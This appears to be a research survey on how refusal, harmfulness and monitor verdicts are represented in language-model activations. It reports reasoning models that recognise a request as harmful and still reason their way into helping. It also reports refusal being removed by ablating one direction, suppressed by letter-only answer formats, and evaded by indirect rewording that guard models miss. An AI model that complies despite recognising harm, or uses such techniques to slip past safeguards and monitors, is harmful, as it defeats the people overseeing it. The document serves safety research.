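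The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma cited its own limitations in all its refusals of harmful requests. With the direction for incomplete questions, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals, and with the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88%. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the first direction most often produced a safety refusal.

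To explain why different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Gemma's dictionary had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. At the middle layer, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists.

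On this account, refusal has a core of features shared across categories and a tail of features for particular topics and styles, such as legal disclaimers or short replies that the question makes no sense. Each category's direction mixes the two. The trade-offs look alike because the core determines whether the model refuses, while the tail affects how it refuses. Steering along an average of ten refusal features gave a similar trade-off, and random features had much weaker effects. The size of the core is less certain, because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless requests, which would create some overlap by itself.

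In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 directions removed at most about 14% of refusals across all categories, while ablating directions computed from a mixture of categories removed 43–79% on average, depending on how the researchers chose the requests. Much of the apparent failure to transfer between categories may come from poorly estimated directions, rather than from each category having its own mechanism. The direction from the general safety category removed only 2.5% of refusals on safety and content-policy requests, the kind it should suit best, but a direction computed from a different sample of the same dataset removed 96% of them.

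### Why training might concentrate refusal

Although refusal could involve many directions, one often dominates. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets attributes this to the stock openings that refusals share, both in many safety training sets and in the models' own answers.

Let h be the activation after the last layer, w_t the fixed vector whose dot product with h gives token t's score, and p_t the probability the model assigns to that token. Suppose a training refusal begins with token s. The loss on that token is −log p_s, and its gradient with respect to h is

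g = Σ_t p_t w_t − w_s

Training lowers the loss by moving activations roughly against this gradient, and so toward w_s. If all refusals start with the same token, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests toward the same vector. The first term depends on the model's predictions, so it can make this push vary between requests, but it usually won't cancel it.

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row per example and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. Its stable rank is

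sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the part of that total that lies along the single best-fitting direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and 4 if they spread evenly over four perpendicular directions.

The refusal openings themselves can be written as a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per possible token, where a 1 marks the token that opens each refusal. The columns are perpendicular, and each has a squared length equal to the number of refusals that start with its token. The stable rank is therefore 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings.

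Labunets applied one small training step toward a refusal in OLMo 2 1B for 60 requests from each of seven datasets, and measured how the middle-layer activation changed. The main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. The changes were concentrated in a few directions, with a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Training steps toward compliant answers or random words moved activations the opposite way along the refusal direction. The match is far from perfect, but it supports the idea that training on first tokens helps create the refusal direction.

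More varied openings raised the stable rank. In the most direct test, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions using 1 to 16 different opening tokens, then compared them at a refusal rate of about 60%. Those trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when the refusal direction was ablated. Throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

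Labunets warns that variety alone is "unlikely a complete defense". The experiments cover one small model and remove only one direction. An attacker who removed several might undo much of the benefit. A high stable rank shows that activations are spread over many directions, but some of those directions may not help the model refuse.

### Influencing refusal and switching it off

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to settle the dispute. It defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, beyond which extra directions add little. Refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of one in both models tested, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. More than one direction was sufficient on its own. Three methods of computing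 a direction each produced one that worked in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama.

This agrees with most of the evidence for cones and for the 11 categories. Many directions influence refusal, but they largely feed into a common decision, so removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to suppress it. As Young points out, even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove more than one.

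The result doesn't extend to all refusals. Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions. Even five directions couldn't reliably control these refusals. Ablation had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it damaged the answers. Removing the safety directions barely helped either. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers computed the safety directions from contrasting requests and the general ones from contrasting answers. Still, a model that refuses because of an instruction may not depend on what safety training taught it. Joad and colleagues similarly found that removing safety directions left many refusals of incomplete requests in place.

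If refusal depends entirely on one direction, removing that direction should eliminate all refusals of harmful requests, whereas many should remain if refusal has several independent mechanisms. In most of the models tested, the results are closer to the first prediction. There are exceptions; for example, Winninger's single-direction attack on Qwen3 8B mostly failed. That failure doesn't prove that several directions are necessary, since a different single direction might have worked.

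A defender has to watch every direction that can suppress refusal, while an attacker needs only one. If refusal depended on a single direction, anything that suppressed refusal would lower the projection onto that direction. Ablating a perpendicular direction can also lower it in later layers. But ablating a representationally independent direction leaves the projection onto the watched direction unchanged by definition, and the first such direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found still had a success rate of about 36%.

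## Does moving a direction change the model's judgment or only its answer?

A model can refuse a request it doesn't judge harmful or carry out one it represents as harmful. The refusal experiments measured behavior, meaning whether the model did what the user asked. The model's internal representation of the request, which researchers read from its activations, can change separately, and so can its stated judgment, the answer it gives when asked whether the request is harmful. Guard models and LLM judges are built to give stated judgments, so a direction that only triggers refusals may matter less for them than one that changes how a model represents harm.

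### Reading harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow a user's request. This suggested that refusal forms partly at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

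To tell whether an activation reflects a request's harmfulness or the model's refusal, the researchers looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. In most other cases harmfulness and refusal occur together, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. None of the requests used jailbreak wording.

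At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, both kinds of mistake were closer to requests that the model treated the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also examined neighboring tokens, and only the last token of the request showed the harmfulness pattern in every model.

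The researchers suggest another possible explanation for the pattern at the end of the prompt, which is that the activations there still represent harmfulness, but wrongly. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, the request's activations would fall in the harmless cluster and the model would answer it. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering next.

Zhao and colleagues compute a harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the last token of the request, and take a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They report that the cosine between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so behavior alone doesn't distinguish the two directions.

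### Asking about harm while steering

To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues put each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally responds to a harmful request with words of refusal, but here the correct answer is a word of agreement. The table shows the typical results.

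| Request | Answer without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer in both rows, which a preference for certain words can't easily explain. If the direction only promoted refusal words, adding it would have produced "No". If it only promoted agreement, adding it in an ordinary conversation would have made the model more willing to help, but it caused refusals. A change in how harmful the model judges the request to be would explain both effects.

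Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusal wording without reversing the model's judgment, because the answer stays "No" for harmless requests. But the answer was already "No", and a push toward refusal wording would keep it there whether or not the judgment had changed.

The harmful requests are a better test. Adding the refusal direction to these changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so a push toward refusal makes the model deny that a harmful request could cause harm. This is strong evidence that the direction doesn't represent harmfulness, because if it did, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". It also means the refusal direction can reverse a stated judgment just by favoring one of the two permitted words. This "No" isn't a refusal in the usual sense, since the model is answering the question instead of declining to.

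### What jailbreaks and fine-tuning leave in place

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, an attack could suppress one and leave the other intact. Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts by how close their activations were to each cluster. The activations had generally moved away from refusal at the end of the prompt, but some jailbreaks still scored high on harmfulness at the last token of the request. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged in models that an attacker had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

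This doesn't hold for every jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its answer. The harmfulness signal is probably harder to remove than the refusal signal, but not impossible to remove.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. Removing one harmfulness direction might therefore stop a model from recognizing some kinds of harm but not others. That would make a single harmfulness direction a narrower weakness than the refusal direction.

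### Latent Guard

The researchers used this signal to build a monitor called Latent Guard. It takes the answering model's activation at the last token of a request and labels the request by whichever cluster is closer, so it doesn't need a second model to read the text. If the label is unsafe, the system can cut off the response.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B on requests that had gotten past the models' refusals through adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They also tested harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused and plain harmful requests that they had wrongly accepted. They describe Latent Guard as competitive overall and especially good on persuasion and wrongly refused requests. On persuasion prompts to Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

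That gap is large, but it is only in recall, because every persuasion prompt in the test was harmful. A monitor can raise its recall by flagging more prompts, harmful or not, so a fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false positive rate. Latent Guard's good results on wrongly refused requests are some evidence that it doesn't flag indiscriminately. Persuasion is only one way to disguise a request, and later work tested Latent Guard on reworded requests.

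The design has a geometric consequence. Let μ₁ be the mean of the harmful cluster and μ₀ the mean of the harmless one. With ordinary distance, an activation x is closer to the harmful cluster exactly when

(μ₁ − μ₀)·x > (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²) / 2

This is a linear probe whose weight vector is the harmfulness direction before scaling. Measuring closeness by cosine also gives a linear rule, with a slightly different weight vector. Latent Guard should therefore withstand changes along the refusal direction, which is nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. But subtracting enough of the harmfulness direction at the layer Latent Guard uses would flip its classification of any request.

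### Models that recognize harm and comply anyway

A model's stated judgment and its behavior can differ without any steering. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models trained to reason at length about mathematics or code. The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning-trained versions did so for 60–95%. In many of these cases, the model reasoned its way into helping, for example by assuming that someone asking how to steal card details was a security tester.

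The same reasoning models labeled 95–99% of those requests unsafe when asked to classify them. This shows that they could still give the right label, but not how well they distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, since a model that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Their reasoning is better evidence, because in more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way to helping, it had first described the request as harmful or illegal.

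To see what changed inside the model, Yong and Bach computed a compliance direction and a perceived-harmfulness direction, each from pairs of answers to the same questions. They instructed the model to help or to refuse for the compliance direction, and to classify requests as unsafe or as safe for the harmfulness direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

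They then asked a model to help classify harmful requests while they steered it. Steering against compliance made the model decline the task ("I cannot assist"), whereas steering against perceived harmfulness made it complete the task with the wrong label ("it is safe"). This contrast is cleaner than the one between "Certainly" and "No" because the test didn't prescribe the answer words. But the paper describes typical outputs and gives no rates, so it isn't clear how often either effect occurs.

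It is also unclear how much the second direction reflects perception. Yong and Bach averaged activations over the model's own responses, which contained the words "safe" and "unsafe", so the direction could partly encode the choice between those words. The choice of tokens matters a great deal, because harmful requests had negative projections, as if they were safe, on a direction computed from responses, but strongly positive projections on one computed from prompts.

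Two other results suggest that the direction captures more than a label. In 102 hand-checked cases, the sentence in which the model justified helping lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9 and raised compliance by 3.1. A replacement sentence with no justification changed them by only 0.1 and −0.2. The model also refused more often when the researchers steered it toward perceived harmfulness just after the justification, even though nobody had asked it for a label.

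### Moral judgments move together

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgments. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differ morally, others in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and others only in how good a thing or situation is. After five annotators checked the categories, 227 pairs remained.

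The researchers gave each phrase to 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and had them continue a sentence such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words minus the total probability of 14 disapproving words. In all 14 models, adding a single acceptable-versus-unacceptable direction at the last token shifted moral judgments, other normative judgments and descriptive judgments alike.

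A direction this general is a convenient handle on a judge's verdicts, but moving a verdict doesn't have to damage the ability to tell good from bad. Suppose the verdict depends on w·x, and let x₁ and x₂ be the activations for the better and worse phrase. Steering both by the same amount gives

w·(x₁ + a r) − w·(x₂ + a r) = w·(x₁ − x₂)

Both scores rise by a(w·r), so the gap between them stays the same. More actions are rated acceptable, but comforting the child still scores higher than mocking it. Real models are only roughly linear after the point of steering, so the gap will change somewhat, but this steering still acts roughly like a change of threshold.

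Removing components can reduce the gap between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Liga and colleagues identified the ten attention heads in each model that contribute most to moral answers. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, removing these heads reduced the gap by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1–3%. Removing the ten identified heads weakened the average preference but did not reverse it.

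The study also found that the models represent some information they hardly use. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, every model gave the annotators' category the highest probability 81–92% of the time. But removing or swapping the direction for that category weakened moral preferences by only 2–11% in seven of eight models tested.

### Large shifts, few changed verdicts

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) shows that a shift in scores can fall far short of changing the verdict. Shi presented moral scenarios in two framings, one asking whether an action was acceptable given a social rule and the other asking whether it was acceptable given its effects on people. Shi then trained linear probes to find one direction for the framing and another for whether the correct answer was "acceptable". In Qwen2.5 7B, projections onto the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing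 but only 0.03 with the correct answer.

Shi steered the model at the last token and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" versus "unacceptable". Steering along the framing direction changed the log-odds by 0.6 to 2.9 on average, depending on the type of question. A change of 2 shifts the odds by a factor of about 7. Accuracy rose only from 0.613 to 0.650.

The main reason is that many answers started far from the boundary. In 59% of the test examples, the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1. If that probability starts at 1%, the log-odds are about −4.6. Adding 2 raises them to −2.6, or a probability of about 7%, so the verdict is still "unacceptable".

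The accuracy figures also fit a change of threshold better than an improvement in moral reasoning. The test had 240 questions, so the rise amounts to nine more correct answers. Eight of them came from the 60 questions about consequences where the correct answer was "acceptable", which the model had previously got right only 18% of the time. The remaining 180 questions together accounted for the other one. Shi reports that positive steering raised the log-odds of "acceptable" for every type of question. That shift would help most where the model had been too strict.

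Shi bases the argument against a general push toward acceptance on ten scenarios where the two framings call for opposite answers. Steering corrected three of the ten rule-framed answers and changed none of the ten consequence-framed ones. But the model had already answered eight of the consequence-framed questions correctly, and Shi acknowledges that the model may have been too confident for steering to change its answers. With ten questions in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

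The framing direction does badly on two of the tests for a serious vulnerability. At a somewhat lower strength, it changed the log-odds by an average of 1.7, while two random vectors changed them by 0.8 and 0.6. The difference is clear, but the random vectors' effects are large enough to suggest that part of the shift comes from general disturbance. Ablating the direction at one layer had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on it.

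A direction's label also doesn't always predict its effect. The framing direction contains almost no information about the correct answer. But on rule-framed questions where the correct answer was "acceptable", steering along it moved the model's answer by 2.0, compared with 1.1 for the direction that tracks the correct answer.

### Answer format alone can suppress refusal

Changing the prompt's instructions can stop refusals without any access to activations. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both in its original form and as an open question without the answer options.

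Llama often refused the open-ended versions of the questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused in open-ended form as on questions it never refused. So a high multiple-choice score shows that the model has the knowledge, but is little evidence of whether it would share it when asked directly.

The instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the presence of options, made refusal less likely. On questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the token that typically begins its refusals had a probability of about 0.5 when the model saw the options without this instruction, and about 0.05 with it. Telling the model only that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability at 0.34–0.52. The effect was the same across three wordings of the instruction and in both the system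 prompt and the user's message.

The activations changed too. For open questions that Llama usually refused, their cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12 at layer 11. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The multiple-choice format therefore kept the refusal signal from forming, rather than just hiding it by limiting the output to four letters. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure a harmfulness direction, so the model may still have represented the questions as hazardous.

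They suggest that selecting a letter competes with refusal. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. This supports the idea of competition. But the probability was still far below its level without the letter-only instruction, so these heads account for only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the heads didn't bring refusal back.

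### Which results overturn a judgment?

The best evidence of a reversed judgment is for the harmfulness direction. Steering along it reversed the model's stated answer for both harmless and harmful requests, and its behavior on harmless requests changed to match. Yong and Bach's classification test is weaker evidence of a reversed judgment. The moral-judgment studies mostly show scores shifting while many verdicts stay the same, and the ranking of better and worse acts probably stays the same too. The letter-only instruction changes the reply, but there is no sign that the model judges the question to be less hazardous.

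Moving the refusal direction also mainly changes the reply rather than the judgment, which leaves a chat model better protected than a classifier. If a chat model still represents a request as harmful after it stops refusing, a monitor such as Latent Guard can use that signal. But when a guard model answers in one word, that word is its verdict, so pushing it toward the wrong word does the same damage whether or not the model still represents the text as harmful.

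## Can one direction flip the verdict of a guard model or an LLM judge?

Researchers have flipped verdicts in a guard model and in several LLM judges by changing activations along one direction. The evidence on guards is more limited. Karne steered Qwen3Guard to flag harmful requests it had missed, but didn't show that steering could also make it miss requests it had flagged. In judges, steering has both raised and lowered scores.

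### The same request in three wordings

Karne's steering experiment was part of a larger study of whether monitors catch the harmful requests that matter most, the ones the protected model would answer. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and compared three versions of each, which ask for the same thing but differ in what Karne calls explicitness. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version also spells out the harm.

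Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the new versions, and an older Claude model stepped in when Opus 5 refused. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then checked them, so this check wasn't fully independent of the writing. Two people also checked 100 sets of three versions. They found the same underlying request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one, so the contrast between indirect wording and the other two is more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

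Karne sent every version to Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 340 requests in indirect form, 71 in direct form and 12 in blunt form. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. The graders compared the answers with the original request, so the model wasn't just giving harmless replies to milder questions.

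The study then ran seven monitors on the same requests: four guard models, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activation with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user requests. The table shows recall on the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a wording that Gemma answered.

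| Monitor | Recall on requests Gemma refused | Recall on requests Gemma answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor had lower recall on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. But on direct requests, even its recall was 78% for refused requests and 39% for answered ones. The probes take Gemma's activations as input, yet they missed more of the 344 requests than three of the four guards did.

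The answered and refused requests differ, so the guards might be worse at detecting milder harms, which Gemma may also be more willing to help with. However, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four guards. Loosening the threshold to an FPR of about 10% didn't remove the gap either, and the guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. With a second model, Qwen3 32B, the gap on indirect requests almost vanished for gpt-oss-safeguard but remained for the other three guards.

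A drop in harmfulness projections may explain why the model and its monitors fail together. Across the 344 requests, the projection onto Gemma's harmfulness direction averaged 3.8 standard deviations lower for the wording Gemma answered than for the blunt wording, with the standard deviation calculated across ordinary requests. Latent Guard applies a threshold to this same projection, so the drop affects it directly. Qwen3Guard has no access to Gemma's activations, but its own harmfulness projection fell by 2.1 standard deviations on the same requests.

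### Steering Qwen3Guard toward bluntness

To test whether explicitness itself changes the verdict, Karne left the text alone and edited the guard's activations. For half of the requests, let Δᵢ be the activation for the blunt version of request i minus the activation for its indirect version, at a given layer. The explicitness direction e is the mean of these differences scaled to length 1, and s is their average length:

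e = mean(Δᵢ) / ‖mean(Δᵢ)‖  s = mean(‖Δᵢ‖)

Karne then took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered, and added αse to the activation of every token. A full step is α = 1. For comparison, Karne also steered along three other kinds of direction with the same step lengths:

- The explicitness direction without its component along the guard's harmfulness direction.
- A direction computed in the same way from 450 harmless requests, each in three wordings.
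- Random directions.

The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Step (α) | Explicitness | Harm component removed | Learned from harmless text | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

Half a step along the explicitness direction raised the flag rate from 26% to 91%, and a full step raised it to 100%. Random directions left it at 26–28%, so the effect is specific to the explicitness direction. The effect also extends to requests that Karne hadn't used to compute the direction.

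A full step is larger than it sounds, though. The differences between individual pairs don't all point the same way, so their average length s is greater than the length of their mean. Karne also added the step at eight layers, and the additions can build up in the residual stream. The guard's harmfulness projection rose by 2.4 standard deviations at half a step and 3.3 at a full step, while rewording produced a difference of 2.1. Smaller steps are therefore better evidence of what an ordinary change in wording can do. A fifth of a step raised the projection by only 1.2 standard deviations but still more than doubled the flag rate, to 57%.

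With the harm component removed from the push, the guard still flagged 85% of the requests at a full step, even though the harmfulness projection hardly changed. The push therefore doesn't work only by raising that projection, and the guard's verdict must depend on other directions too. A threshold on the harmfulness projection alone also has a recall of 13% on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, compared with 26% for the guard. But as Karne points out, removing one difference-in-means direction can't rule out that information about harm remains elsewhere, so the 85% may not be due to bluntness alone.

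The direction learned only from harmless requests is better evidence that bluntness matters by itself. It raised the flag rate to 96% at a full step. It also raised the harmfulness projection by 3.8 standard deviations, more than the original explicitness direction did. In this guard, the difference between blunt and indirect wording overlaps heavily with the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

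All these results are shifts toward "unsafe" in one guard model. No steering result shows that subtracting the direction from a blunt harmful request's activations changes the verdict to "safe". This is plausible because Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the requests in blunt form and only 40% in indirect form, but rewording changes activations along many directions at once. Random pushes of twice a full step cut the flag rate to 7%, which Karne attributes to general damage to the model.

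Karne also steered the guard only on harmful requests. If the same steering made the guard flag harmless requests too, it would just be acting like a lower threshold for flagging.

### Combining monitors

Developers often run several monitors at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors and flagged a request if either monitor did. With each monitor's threshold set at a 1% FPR, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. However, the pair's FPR was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116. Most of the pair's advantage therefore came from flagging more requests overall.

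When Karne tightened the thresholds to keep each pair's false positive rate at 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two monitors' scores instead reduced misses for only one of the 21 pairs, to 133. Flagging a request when any of the seven monitors flagged it raised misses to 184.

The stricter thresholds seem to explain this better than the shared blind spot to which Karne attributes it, although 15 of the pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. At a combined FPR of 1%, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 163 requests together. If their misses had been independent, they would still have missed about 149, only slightly fewer than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone.

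### Retraining the guard

If a guard treats explicitness as a sign of harm, training it on the same request in several wordings might stop it from doing so. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, reset its threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary requests, and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form.

The table shows recall on those 105 requests, on 24 benchmarks that Karne kept out of training, and separately on the five of those benchmarks that are based on persuasion. It also shows the FPR on XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing words that suggest harm, such as a question about killing a computer process.

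| Harmful training requests | Harmless training requests | Recall, answered requests | FPR, XSTest | Recall, 24 benchmarks | Recall, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original wording | Ordinary | 42% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary | 98% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
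| Three wordings | Three wordings and hard negatives | 91% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Original wording | Ordinary and hard negatives | 4% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |

Training the guard on three wordings of only the harmful requests raised recall to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because all the reworded text in its training data was labeled "unsafe". Using three wordings of the harmless requests as well cut that figure to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. Loosening the original guard's threshold could not have matched this result, since that guard caught only 68% of the answered requests even at a false positive rate of 10%.

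The main side effect was a rise in the FPR from 0.4% to 9.4% on harmless requests that contain words suggesting harm. Training on the original wording raised the FPR even more, so the rewordings didn't cause the rise. In both training sets, such words appeared almost entirely in requests labeled unsafe.

To reduce false positives, Karne added 1,350 hard negatives (harmless examples that look harmful) from OR-Bench, a benchmark for measuring over-refusal. The FPR on XSTest barely changed, while recall on persuasion attacks fell from 36% to 4%. Without the three wordings to counteract them, the same examples cut recall on answered requests from the original guard's 24% to 4%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench requests, like persuasion attacks, are indirect and close to harmful topics, so labeling many of them safe made the guard less likely to flag requests in that style, whether or not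 they were harmful.

A different set of harmless examples worked better. Karne used 450 safe requests containing harm words, each in three wordings, and added a penalty for changing the guard's original verdict probabilities on harmless text. This halved the false positive rate on XSTest to 4.8% and left recall on answered requests almost unchanged at 88%. Recall on persuasion fell to 23%, which was still well above the original guard's 8%.

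The pattern was similar in Llama Guard 3, with larger side effects. Training on three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests raised recall on answered requests from 5% to about 90%, but it also raised the false positive rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 30%. The extra examples and the penalty reduced that rate to 13%.

These tests used text, and Karne didn't repeat the steering experiment on the retrained guards. The tests show that training can make a verdict depend less on wording, but they don't show that it protects the verdict from direct changes to the activations.

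### Steering bias into and out of a judge

LLM judges are also swayed by features unrelated to an answer's quality. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges that scored answers from 1 to 10. The researchers left each answer's content unchanged but added cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer or a claim that its author was an extremist. Negative cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). Positive cues had much less effect. Human raters checked some of the cues and considered the answers about equally good with and without them, so the judges' score changes were unwarranted.

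To find a direction for each kind of cue, the researchers took pairs of inputs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. They computed the change in activation at the last token before the score, then summarized these changes as a single direction in several ways, such as taking the main axis along which they varied or training a linear classifier to separate biased activations from ordinary ones.

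They then steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer. They added the direction to clean inputs to test whether it could reproduce the bias, and subtracted it from biased inputs to test whether that could restore the original scores. They chose the strongest steering that still gave a valid score at least 93% of the time and preserved the ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable cue in the text.

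Xu and colleagues measure the effect with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores. For two sets of n scores, each sorted from lowest to highest, it is

W₁ = (|s₁ − t₁| + … + |s_n − t_n|) / n

If every score falls by two points, W₁ is 2. The table shows the shift on clean inputs, then the share of the original bias that each method removed from biased inputs.

| Cue | Shift from steering | Shift from random directions | Shift from text cue | Bias removed by steering | Bias removed by text edit |
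|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 62% | 11% |
| Reviewers disliked it | 3.43 | 0.31 | 1.66 | 61% | 9% |
| Unreviewed AI output | 1.13 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 52% | 15% |

Steering shifted scores in both directions. Across the six cues the researchers checked, the shifts were roughly 6 to 11 times as large as those from random vectors of the same length at the same layer. This is stronger evidence than Karne's for a two-way effect, but it concerns quality scores rather than safety verdicts, and these figures come from one small judge.

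The steering steps were also large, shifting scores about twice as far as the text cues did, so steering did more than reproduce the natural bias. It also disturbed the ranking of answers. For the note about reviewers, the rank correlation between steered and original scores was 0.58, compared with about 0.95 for random vectors. A uniform drop would have left the correlation near 1, but a drop of 3.4 points from an average below 6 pushes many scores to the bottom of the scale, where differences disappear.

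The direction may partly represent a low score rather than the cue that caused it, because the researchers computed it from pairs whose scores had changed a lot, using activations from just before the judge gave its score. A control with swapped directions partly supports this reading. Steering with another cue's direction had 40–50% of the effect of the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random vector. The directions for different cues therefore share a component, perhaps a general push toward lower scores, but each also has a component specific to its cue.

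Xu and colleagues estimate that each kind of bias spans three to five dimensions, so a single direction doesn't capture all of it. They describe the direction they steered as sufficient to control the score, but don't claim that the judge's ordinary bias depends on it alone. The bias directions are still informative about ordinary scoring, since a simple classifier using projections onto them predicted which answers would lose a point or more. On three benchmarks not used in its training, the classifier's AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text.

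### One judgment, several output formats

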